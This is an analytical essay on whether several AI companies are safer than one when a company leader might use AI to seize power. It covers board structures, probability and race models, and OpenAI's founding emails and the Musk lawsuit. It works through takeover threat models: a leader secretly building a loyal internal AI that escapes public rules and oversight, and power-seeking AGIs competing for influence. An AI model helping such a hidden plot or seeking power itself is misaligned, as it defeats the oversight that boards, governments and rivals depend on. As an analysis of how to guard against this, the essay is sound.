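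The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders' shares, elects most of Anthropic's board. Its four trustees are a health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The directors they choose have the formal power to dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the outcome of a conflict between Amodei and the trust could depend on the employees, as it did at OpenAI in 2023.

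OpenAI's directors also answer to a body without shareholders. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the company's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. Altman has no special block of votes to stop the directors from firing him. But his quick return after the board fired him in 2023 showed that a board has little practical power to remove a leader if the company would collapse without him.

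Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together outvote all other shareholders of its parent company, but they don't run its AI work. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and works under Sundar Pichai, who runs the company. Pichai could dismiss Hassabis, and the board could dismiss Pichai. Google therefore has more people who could stop a plot by the head of its AI work, but fewer who could stop one by its founders.

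Meta and SpaceX have the weakest internal checks. Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of Meta's votes and Musk has long had a large majority at SpaceX. A board could try to dismiss either man, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors.

Voting rules affect how hard it would be to remove a power-seeking leader, but they are weak evidence of whether a company has one. They don't show that Zuckerberg and Musk are more likely to seek power in the sense used here. Shares with extra votes are common. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A founder may also want extra votes to stop investors from forcing a sale or cutting research.

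They also leave open who can use the strongest models before release. Shareholders elect directors, and directors hire executives, but the executives normally decide which staff and projects get access and how much computing power each receives, unless the board sets its own rules and can check that managers follow them. OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. But a plotter with exclusive access doesn't need to release anything. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company. They might notice a secret project if managers let them see how the whole company uses its models.

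Boards are also slow. If AI research ran at nine times its old pace, a chief executive could gain nine months' worth of progress between monthly meetings.

### What the leaders have said

Leaders of AI companies have acknowledged that people like themselves might be a danger. In June 2023 Altman said that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that the board's ability to fire him was important. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei listed AI companies among the groups that might use powerful AI to seize control. He admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one, and that the governance of such companies deserved a lot of scrutiny. Zuckerberg's warning in August about the concentration of AI in a few companies applied to his competitors at least as much as to Meta.

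Such statements are weak evidence because power-seeking and restrained leaders have similar reasons to make them. A warning about power grabs is easy to make and reassures employees and regulators. A sincere leader may also change his mind once he could take control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has a 20% chance of being power-seeking, and that 95% of restrained leaders and 90% of power-seeking ones would make such a statement. After hearing it, an observer should lower the chance that the leader is power-seeking from 20% to about 19%.

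An action is stronger evidence about a leader's motives if a power-seeking leader would be reluctant to take it. If 30% of restrained leaders would permanently give up the power to block their own dismissal, but only 5% of power-seeking ones would, then seeing a leader do so should lower the probability that the leader seeks power from 20% to 4%. Anthropic's founders gave up part of this power when they let a trust elect most of the board, but kept part of it through the special share.

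In January 2026 Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Outsiders can test whether the public model refuses, but they can't test a version that the company keeps for its own use. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's main public models, not to some specialised ones. A leader who wanted a loyal AI could therefore have one without changing the public model.

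### Deciding without knowing

Former colleagues probably know the most about these leaders. In one study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, students at first found the narcissists in their discussion groups confident and entertaining, but after several weeks called them hostile and arrogant. Several leaders of AI companies have worked together for years, long enough to revise their first impressions of each other. But they also compete for money and staff, which gives them a motive to believe the worst of each other and say so in public.

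Even a good test would leave much doubt about which leaders seek power. Suppose one leader in ten is power-seeking, and a test correctly identifies 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the restrained ones. More than half of the leaders it flags would be restrained. If all five leaders in the table passed, there would still be an 11% chance that at least one was power-seeking, assuming their characters are independent. No existing personality test comes close to this accuracy for something so rare and extreme.

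Governments, boards and rival companies therefore have to choose their precautions before they know whether a leader seeks power. A rule that lets outsiders inspect training records, or requires several people to approve secret uses of the best models, doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. It would still apply if power changed a leader after his appointment, or if a worse leader replaced him. A restrained leader has less to lose from such rules than a power-seeking one, but he may still object because they could slow his company down or expose its secrets to a competitor. Rivals could easily be wrong to treat his objection as proof of bad intentions.

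## The odds with one, two or three companies

Nobody knows how likely the head of an AI company is to seek power. The model below is an original illustration, with invented numbers, of how the danger changes as companies join the race. It assumes that each leader has the same chance *p* of being power-seeking, independently of the others. With *n* companies, the chance that at least one leader is power-seeking is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them are is *p*ⁿ. The table uses a *p* of 20%.

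| Companies | At least one power-seeking leader | All leaders power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% |

With three companies, there is a 38.4% chance that exactly one leader is power-seeking, a 9.6% chance that two are and a 0.8% chance that all three are. So a three-company race with any power-seeking leader usually has just one, facing two restrained rivals.

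### How much rivals have to help

A leader who wants control may fail to get it. Suppose the power-seeking head of a lone company succeeds half the time, which makes the total risk 20% × 50% = 10%. With three companies, at least one leader is much more likely to seek power, so the total risk is lower only if rivalry cuts the chance of success below about 20.5%. With two companies, the chance of success must fall below about 27.8%.

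Past coups also succeeded about half the time. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. This rate is a weak guide to what the head of an AI company could do, because Powell and Thyne counted only attempts by soldiers or others inside the state, and called a coup successful if the plotters held power for seven days. They also left out plots that never became open attempts, whereas a leader with secretly loyal AI might stay hidden until nobody could stop him.

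A single success rate also doesn't account for what kind of rivals the leader faces. Restrained rivals can audit his AI, expose him or supply the government with a substitute. In the next table, the chance of success therefore depends on how many restrained rivals there are. If there are none, the chance stays at 50%, whether one leader wants control or several do.

| Effect of restrained rivals | Chance of success against none, one and two | Total risk, one company | Two companies | Three companies |
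|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50%, 50%, 50% | 10% | 18% | 24.4% |
| The first halves the chance, the second adds nothing | 50%, 25%, 25% | 10% | 10% | 12.4% |
| Each halves the chance | 50%, 25%, 12.5% | 10% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Each cuts the chance by four-fifths | 50%, 10%, 2% | 10% | 5.2% | 2.1% |

In the two middle rows, the risk is exactly the same with two companies as with one, whatever the value of *p*. Call the companies A and B. Adding B creates a new danger, that only B's leader is power-seeking, which is exactly as likely as the danger that only A's leader is. There are then two equally likely ways for a power-seeking leader to face a restrained one, so a second company lowers the total risk only if a restrained rival cuts the power-seeking leader's chance of success by more than half. Whether a second company helps depends on what a restrained rival can do, and the number of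 power-seeking leaders affects only the size of the difference.

In the bottom row, restrained rivals are very effective, but with three companies, about two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the roughly 10% of races in which at least two leaders seek power.

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives a reason to expect that rivals make success less likely. In its model of conflict between AIs, an attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defense. Suppose an attack takes three months to prepare, and a rival is one month behind and needs one month to prepare its defense. The rival is ready after two months, so the attack fails. If the attack took six weeks, it would succeed. An attacker who wants to rule alone has to win this contest against every rival while dividing its resources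 among the attacks.

A power-seeking rival defends itself too, so the table may overstate the chance that one leader ends up ruling alone when several want to. But a company that can protect its own computers may be unable to protect anyone else, so the leader could leave it alone and still take over the government.

### When the leaders are alike

The model so far assumes that the leaders' characters are independent of each other, which is doubtful if AI companies tend to select people who seek power.

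In the extreme case, the leaders are all alike, so there is a 20% chance that all of them are power-seeking and an 80% chance that none is, however many companies there are. Going from one company to three doesn't make a power-seeking leader any more likely, but such a leader also never faces a restrained rival, so the total risk is 10% in every row of the table.

In a middle case, the leaders have a 50% chance of being all alike and a 50% chance of being independent. With three companies, the chance of at least one power-seeking leader is then 34.4%, and the chance that all three are power-seeking is 10.4%. If restrained rivals have no effect, the total risk falls from 24.4% with fully independent leaders to 17.2%. If each restrained rival cuts the chance of success by four-fifths, the total risk rises from 2.1% to 6.1%. In both cases, similarity between leaders brings the risk closer to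 that of a single company.

Nobody has measured how alike the heads of AI companies are in this respect, but researchers have measured how alike the companies' AI systems are. This matters because restrained rivals would use their AI to look for a plot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will fail independently,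 as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) expresses such overlap as an effective number of forecasters. Ten copies of the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This fits the formula *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of forecasters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, three companies' models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

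Looking for a secret loyalty is a different task from forecasting, so the AIs' errors may overlap more or less than they do in forecasting. Suppose two restrained companies each have AI that misses half of all plots. If the misses are independent, a quarter of plots go undetected by either company. If their AIs always miss the same plots, half go undetected, and the second company adds nothing, as in the second row of the table.

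### One bad apple or one good apple

With three companies, if a single bad actor is enough to cause the harm, the risk is as high as the 48.8% chance that at least one leader is power-seeking. If a single good actor is enough to prevent it, the risk is at most 0.8%, the chance that all three leaders are power-seeking. The first figure is 61 times the second, even though the leaders are the same in both cases.

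In the comments on a forum copy of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), readers debated which structure fits AI, though they were discussing misaligned AI rather than power-seeking leaders. One reader compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn of good and bad AIs. The reader thought one bad draw could be catastrophic because attacking people is easier than protecting them, and a good AI that arrived three months earlier would not help much. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a disastrous AI, for example, three independent projects have a 14% chance of producing at least one.

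One of the post's co-authors summed up this argument as "one bad apple spoils the bunch" but replied that a single responsible company might make up for the others. It could share a way to align AI, produce strong evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that safe practices are commercially viable. The reader guessed that sharing an alignment method would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, producing the evidence 30%, and showing commercial viability 20%. But the reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

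The co-author thought the good-apple view was much the better one for the next few years, but might fail once AI could design world-ending weapons. The co-author later became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

A restrained company will find it harder to stop a rival leader who seeks power than to prevent an accident. Sharing a way to align AI helps a careless competitor avoid an accident, but it could also help a power-seeking leader, because he needs AI that does what he intends. To stop him, the restrained company has to find out what he is doing and block it.

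Nuclear security experts have debated a similar problem. Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure, partly because a new guard may be working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also contain a traitor more easily. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the site is in serious danger, but with 20 guards, one traitor should make little difference. Three AGI companies are closer to the five-guard case, where one traitor matters a lot.

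Sagan also feared that each guard would rely on the others to do the work. Similarly, each of two restrained companies might leave the expensive job of checking a power-seeking leader to the other. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the three ways in which Sagan thought extra guards could do harm and found support for two. Bunn showed that how much harm extra guards do depends on the assumptions. If each guard starts out 75% effective and every new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, a force of six is useless. If every new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, a larger force can do far better, and its effectiveness never falls to zero. How much a second restrained company would add is just as uncertain.

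Rules can sometimes replace the bad-apple structure with the good-apple one. Bunn points out that a larger force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. An army could likewise require software from two AI companies to authorize every drone shot, so that misusing the drones would take two power-seeking leaders instead of one. With a *p* of 20%, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two leaders is power-seeking but only a 4% chance that both are.

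### Leaders who mean well

Some power-seeking leaders may want control for the good of all. If several do, one of them may act because of an honest mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each will take it only if it seems good for everyone. A harmful action will still happen if just one of them overrates it enough.

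The chance of this is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, but *p* is now the chance that one person makes the mistake. In one example, the action has a true value of −1, and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With three people, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and with four it is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning, take a vote or act only if the benefit looks large, because someone who alone wants to act has probably misjudged the action. This argument might restrain a leader who honestly wants the best for everyone, but it gives a leader who wants control for himself no reason to hold back, since his decision doesn't rest on a mistake about the common good.

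Tan applies the curse to the AGI race. If a leader believes that a rival's AI is less safe than their own, they have more reason to deploy first when the possible disaster is worse, so the leaders most worried about catastrophe may race the hardest.

Acting alone can also do good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. A restrained company that exposes a rival may likewise have to act against the wishes of the rest of the industry. If companies always waited for a majority, they would be less likely to act on a well-meant mistake but also less likely to warn others of danger.

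### Why leaders differ from AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that many superintelligent AIs would probably be safer than one. Suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner shares our values. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will share our values. The philosophers think people would probably do better with these AGIs as allies, unless the AGIs fight long wars with human casualties.

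The argument depends on having many AGIs with independent values. With only three, there is a 73% chance that none shares humanity's values. A million copies of one company's model wouldn't help much, because they would probably all have the same values. The odds for leaders look much better if 80% of them are restrained, because three companies will then almost always include at least one restrained leader.

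But a restrained leader may be a weaker ally than a friendly AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define AGIs as power-seeking, so the friendly AGIs in their thought experiment also compete for influence and differ from the hostile ones only in their values. A restrained leader may refuse to build weapons, or wait for a court to rule while a power-seeking rival acts. A small share of friendly AGIs could therefore protect people better than a much larger share of restrained leaders.

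Unlike an AGI that acts on its own, a human plotter also depends on people who might refuse to help, at least until AI replaces those people.

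## How one power-seeking leader changes what the others do

A restrained leader who thinks a rival would use AGI to take control has more to fear from losing to him than from losing to another restrained leader. She may then take risks she would otherwise refuse, even if she is wrong about him.

### Matching the most reckless company

In Polborn's model, each company decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger against its competitors, but they also raise the chance of crossing an unknown threshold beyond which the AI destroys everyone.

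Let *x* be how loose a company's restrictions are. If there is no disaster, a company's probability of winning is its *x*^*α* divided by the sum of every company's *x*^*α*. Here *α* measures how decisive stronger AI is. When *α* is near 0, every company has about the same chance, and when it is very high, the company with the strongest AI almost always wins. A disaster is worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth *π*, which can differ between leaders. The chance of a disaster depends only on the loosest restrictions any company chooses.

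Because of that last assumption, a company that is stricter than its loosest rival gains no safety and only lowers its own chance of winning. Every company therefore loosens its restrictions to match the loosest one, even if the leaders value victory very differently.

A level of restriction is stable only if even the leader with the highest *π*, the one keenest to win, thinks that loosening restrictions further isn't worth the danger. If that leader would gain by loosening them, the others have to follow.

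Polborn works out an example in which the danger rises in proportion to *x*. With *N* companies, the odds of disaster (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are (*N* − 1)*απ*/(*N*² + *Nπ*), where *π* is the highest value that any leader puts on winning. The table uses this formula with *α* = 3 and assumed *π* values of 0.1 for restrained leaders and 0.5 for power-seeking ones. With these values, a restrained leader would accept up to a 9% chance of disaster to turn certain defeat into victory, and a power-seeking one up to 33%.

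| Companies | Chance of disaster if all leaders are restrained | If at least one is power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.2% |

One power-seeking leader among three more than triples the risk, even though the other two leaders' goals don't change. A second or third power-seeking leader doesn't raise the risk further, because only the highest *π* affects it.

These are the lowest risks the companies can sustain. An outcome where every company drops all restrictions is also stable, because a company that held back alone would lose the race without preventing the disaster. If stronger AI is decisive enough, this is the only stable outcome, however little the leaders care about winning. With *α* at 30 instead of 3, even two restrained leaders face a 42% risk of disaster.

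The important variable in the model is how much danger a leader will accept in order to win. Power-seeking leaders won't necessarily accept more than others. Someone who hopes to rule for decades has a strong interest in surviving, and a leader who doesn't seek power may be optimistic and careless.

The leaders in Polborn's model also don't care who beats them. Adding a fear of one rival, like the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, can raise the chance of disaster considerably. Suppose there are two companies, and a restrained leader still values her own victory at 0.1 but values her rival's at −0.4. The chance of disaster is then 31%, compared with 23.1% in the table, even though the difference between winning and losing is 0.5 in both cases. It is higher because a disaster is a smaller loss to her if she would otherwise expect to live under a dictator.

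Her fear has this effect even if it is mistaken. When two restrained leaders each mistake the other for a power-seeker, the risk is 31%, when it could have been 6.7%.

### Why more companies can mean less recklessness

In the table, a third company slightly lowers the risk. With two equal companies, a company that increases its *x* by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points. The gain falls to about 0.67 points with three companies and about 0.56 with four, because a small improvement is less likely to beat everybody else. The loss from a disaster doesn't shrink in the same way, since each company loses everything however many others there are. This is slightly offset because each company expects to win less often and so has less to lose. Polborn's result therefore requires that no leader value victory more than they fear disaster.

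Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when nobody knows anyone's capability, because in their model a company's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and it is less likely to win when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, all the companies use their AI at once, and any of them can cause the disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that companies share a fixed pool of resources, so splitting it among more companies leaves less for safety. Polborn's companies have no budgets, and loosening restrictions takes no resources.

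Polborn also assumes that the same threshold applies to every company, so three companies with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than one. This assumption fits a flaw common to all of them, such as a training method that stops working at a certain level of capability, but not accidents that happen separately, such as a badly secured test at one company. If each company independently ran the risk in the table's first column, the total risk would be 13% with two companies and 17% with three.

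Finally, the comparison holds the leaders' characters fixed, but a new company brings a new leader. Suppose again that each leader has a 20% chance of being power-seeking, and that everybody knows which leaders are. The average chance of disaster is then 12.6% with two companies and 13.9% with three. The risk rises because the new leader might be power-seeking, which would make everyone less careful, and this outweighs the small increase in the other companies' care that comes from adding a company.

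### How suspicion spreads

Leaders usually don't know each other's characters. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that, under this uncertainty, a very small chance of facing an aggressive opponent can make everyone arm, even though almost all the players in their model would prefer that nobody did.

Two countries decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how much it would lose by building, whether in money or by violating its principles, but not how much the other would lose. A country that builds alone gains a small amount *µ*, before subtracting that loss, and one that stays unarmed while the other builds loses *d*. A country that thinks the other will build with probability *p* should build whenever its own loss from building is below (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*.

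Suppose that *d* is 10, *µ* is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 5% of countries have a cost below 0.4 and will build whatever the other does. Every country knows this, so *p* is at least 5%, and building is worthwhile for any country with a cost below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, which is 11% of countries. If 11% will build, more countries have reason to, and the share rises with each step of reasoning: 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

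For companies, "building" could mean giving up safety work to go faster. The 5% are power-seeking leaders, and the next few percent are leaders who are nearly as tempted. A restrained leader might race even if she is almost certain that her rival doesn't seek power, because she expects him to worry that she does, or that she is worried about him.

With a third company, everyone races after four steps of reasoning instead of eight, assuming a company loses the full 10 if it is slower than even one racing rival.

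Fear doesn't always spread. It reaches everyone if, for every cost *c*, the share of players with a cost below *c* is at least *c*/*d*, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If the other 95% of countries in the example had costs between 5 and 8, none of them would be tempted at 0.88, and only the original 5% would build. An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had two kinds of state, greedy ones and "security seekers", who want only to be safe. Baliga and Sjöström point out that security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. So it matters whether leaders divide sharply into restrained and power-seeking ones, or whether many of them are opportunists somewhere in between, who pass the fear along.

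The process also stops if everyone knows one player's preferences. In a race between two companies, one leader may therefore be able to stop it by proving that she is restrained.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AGI companies badly. One is that every country would rather build the weapon than be the only one without it. Some people would rather lose the race than build it. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard in 1942 that a bomb might set off the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. He later agreed to go on if the danger was below about three in a million. A leader like that won't race unless she thinks the danger is tiny, even if she is sure her rivals will.

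The countries in the example also decide only once, while companies can watch one another for years. The countries' costs are independent of each other, whereas AI leaders have often worked together and read the same arguments. A company that cuts its safety work also endangers itself, unlike a country that builds a weapon. Fear may therefore spread more slowly among companies than in the example, and some leaders may never join in.

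A threat can even have the opposite effect. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), which presents a later bargaining model, found that aggression provokes more aggression when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. In a race between AGI companies, the first-mover advantage may well be large and a disaster very damaging, and the theory doesn't settle which would matter more to a frightened leader.

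### Can restrained leaders recognise each other?

In their 2004 model, Baliga and Sjöström found that simple announcements could bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if aggressive players were rare enough. This was true even though every player in the model wants the other side to stay unarmed, which seems to make asking about intentions pointless.

Each player says either "dove" or "hawk". Players with high costs say "dove" and mean it. The most aggressive players also say "dove", hoping that the other side will stay unarmed. Only moderately tough players say "hawk". They want to match the other player's choice, and saying "hawk" lets them predict it. If both players say "hawk", they recognise each other as moderately tough, and neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", peaceful players don't build and the most aggressive do.

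This works because the moderately tough players have left the group of doves. Fear had spread through them from the most aggressive players to the peaceful ones. A peaceful player who meets a dove still runs a small risk of being cheated, but no longer has to worry about the moderately tough players.

In real negotiations, the most dangerous side may likewise sound the most reasonable. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, though Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement. In September 2026 the heads of four AI companies all endorsed slower development. If the theory applies, hearing the same friendly message from all of them should reassure a rival only to the extent that power-seeking leaders are rare to begin with.

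Talking may not help if the first mover has a large advantage, because a player who would strike even if the other side held back has no reason to coordinate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in 2026 that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing, ABC News reported. If Russell is right, even leaders with ordinary motives may be unable to avoid a race by talking.

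According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, trustworthy players can reassure each other with risky gestures if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy players will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restrained leader would accept a 30% risk of losing the race to get an agreement that all companies slow down, and a power-seeking leader would accept only 10%. Other leaders can then tell the two apart by whether they make a gesture that carries a 20% risk, because only the restrained leader will make it. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports a laboratory test of Kydd's model that found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

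To build trust, a company might publish the test scores of its unreleased models, or stop for a month and let a rival monitor its training runs. But a power-seeking leader may take the same risk if he expects to profit from the rival's trust later, for instance by resuming in secret. A gesture that is safe today could also ruin a company once AI does the research. If research moves nine times faster, a company that stops for a month gives up progress that used to take nine months, which may be more than any restrained leader will risk. Leaders who want to build trust would therefore have to start early.

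### The fear that created OpenAI

The number of companies is fixed in the models, but the industry's history suggests that fear of one leader can also lead people to start new competitors.

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to the *OpenAI email archives*, which the founders' later lawsuit made public. Google owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time, which Demis Hassabis ran. In February 2016, Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

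Musk also blamed Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified in 2026 that Page had thought human extinction acceptable if AI survived, and had called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk said that OpenAI existed because of that remark and that he wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit" (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

The emails show that the founders feared DeepMind, but they contain little evidence that anyone there wanted to rule the world. In another email that month, Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably above 10%. Assuming the worst about rivals is what makes suspicion spread in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

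Competition with DeepMind began the day the founders announced OpenAI. Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make large counteroffers to the whole team "to try to kill it", and proposed paying everyone $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. Two months later, Musk wanted to raise offers again, warning that otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

The founders also had a theory of how several companies could be safer than one. In March 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a journalist saying that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". Others doubted this. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents had warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

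Some of this evidence deserves caution. Altman was asking a very rich man for support, and he had a reason to stress the threat from Google because Musk already feared it. One reader of the archives blamed OpenAI for intensifying a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. Another replied that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves, and would have found some other fault with Google if Page had been more tactful. Both could be right, since people can sincerely fear a rival and also use that fear to justify what they already wanted to do.

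### "An AGI dictatorship"

Within two years, the founders feared one another. In 2017 they discussed setting up a for-profit company because OpenAI needed far more money than donations could provide. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, according to a message from his go-between, Shivon Zilis, that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have 25% of the influence.

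Brockman and Sutskever backed out on September 20. They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They said they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship, and therefore objected to any arrangement under which Musk "could become a dictator".

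Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. Their letter also asked Altman why the CEO title was so important to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. Musk answered within minutes that he had had enough, and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

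This is close to the situation in the theory. None of the four could prove what he would do with control, and two of them refused to rely on a promise. It was enough for those two that Musk might become power-seeking, even if he wasn't already, and that nobody could stop him then.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI would certainly fail against Google without drastic changes. Brockman replied that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it should lose rather than destroy the world in a close finish. This is an unusual commitment for someone in a race, but it was Compton's first reaction too. In Polborn's terms, it means a very low *π*.

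Musk left the board the next month. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, saying that they wanted to put safety first. Doubting that OpenAI would be careful enough was sufficient reason for that split, even for someone who didn't think Altman wanted to be a dictator. Musk founded xAI as a for-profit company in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

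Three more companies joined a field that its founders thought Google might win alone, each started at least partly by people who didn't trust an existing company. This was useful if rivals can check one another, but it also gave every later leader more competitors to fear.

### What the court decided

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and each side accused the other of seeking control. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk cared about beating Google, not about OpenAI's nonprofit status (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that AI would end up "killing us all" if profit-seekers had any part in it, but later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

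Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). He described a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk answered that it should perhaps pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk wanted control only at the beginning but refused to sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). In Kydd's terms, Musk declined to send a costly signal. But Altman was a defendant and by then Musk's competitor, and founders may refuse such contracts for ordinary business reasons.

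On May 18 the nine jurors found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They also didn't rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

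The case produced emails and sworn testimony, but no finding about who wanted to control AGI. The emails are the better evidence because the founders wrote them before becoming competitors. They still need to be read with care, since OpenAI chose which ones to publish on its website and added its own commentary. In *The truth Elon left out*, for instance, OpenAI states as fact that the 2017 talks failed because the others wouldn't give Musk absolute control.

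### Should the well-meaning race to win?

Altman's first email to Musk contains the beginning of an argument that many AI developers have since found persuasive. In full, it might run as follows:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. Without us, the winner may well be reckless or power-seeking.
4. We would build AGI more carefully and use it better.
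5. By joining the race, we improve the chance of a good winner by more than we add to the danger.

If all five statements are true, a well-meaning developer should race. Each is open to challenge.

The claim that AGI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling. Perhaps no single company could stop the others, but if every company builds AGI for that reason, together they cause what each thinks it can't prevent. OpenAI's founders took DeepMind's progress as given, then started a competitor that gave DeepMind a reason to hurry.

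A large first-mover advantage makes winning more valuable but also makes the race more dangerous. In Polborn's model, a large advantage (a high *α*) increases recklessness, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model it makes talk useless. If the advantage is small, a power-seeking leader who comes first may not be able to take over, so the other leaders have less need to beat him.

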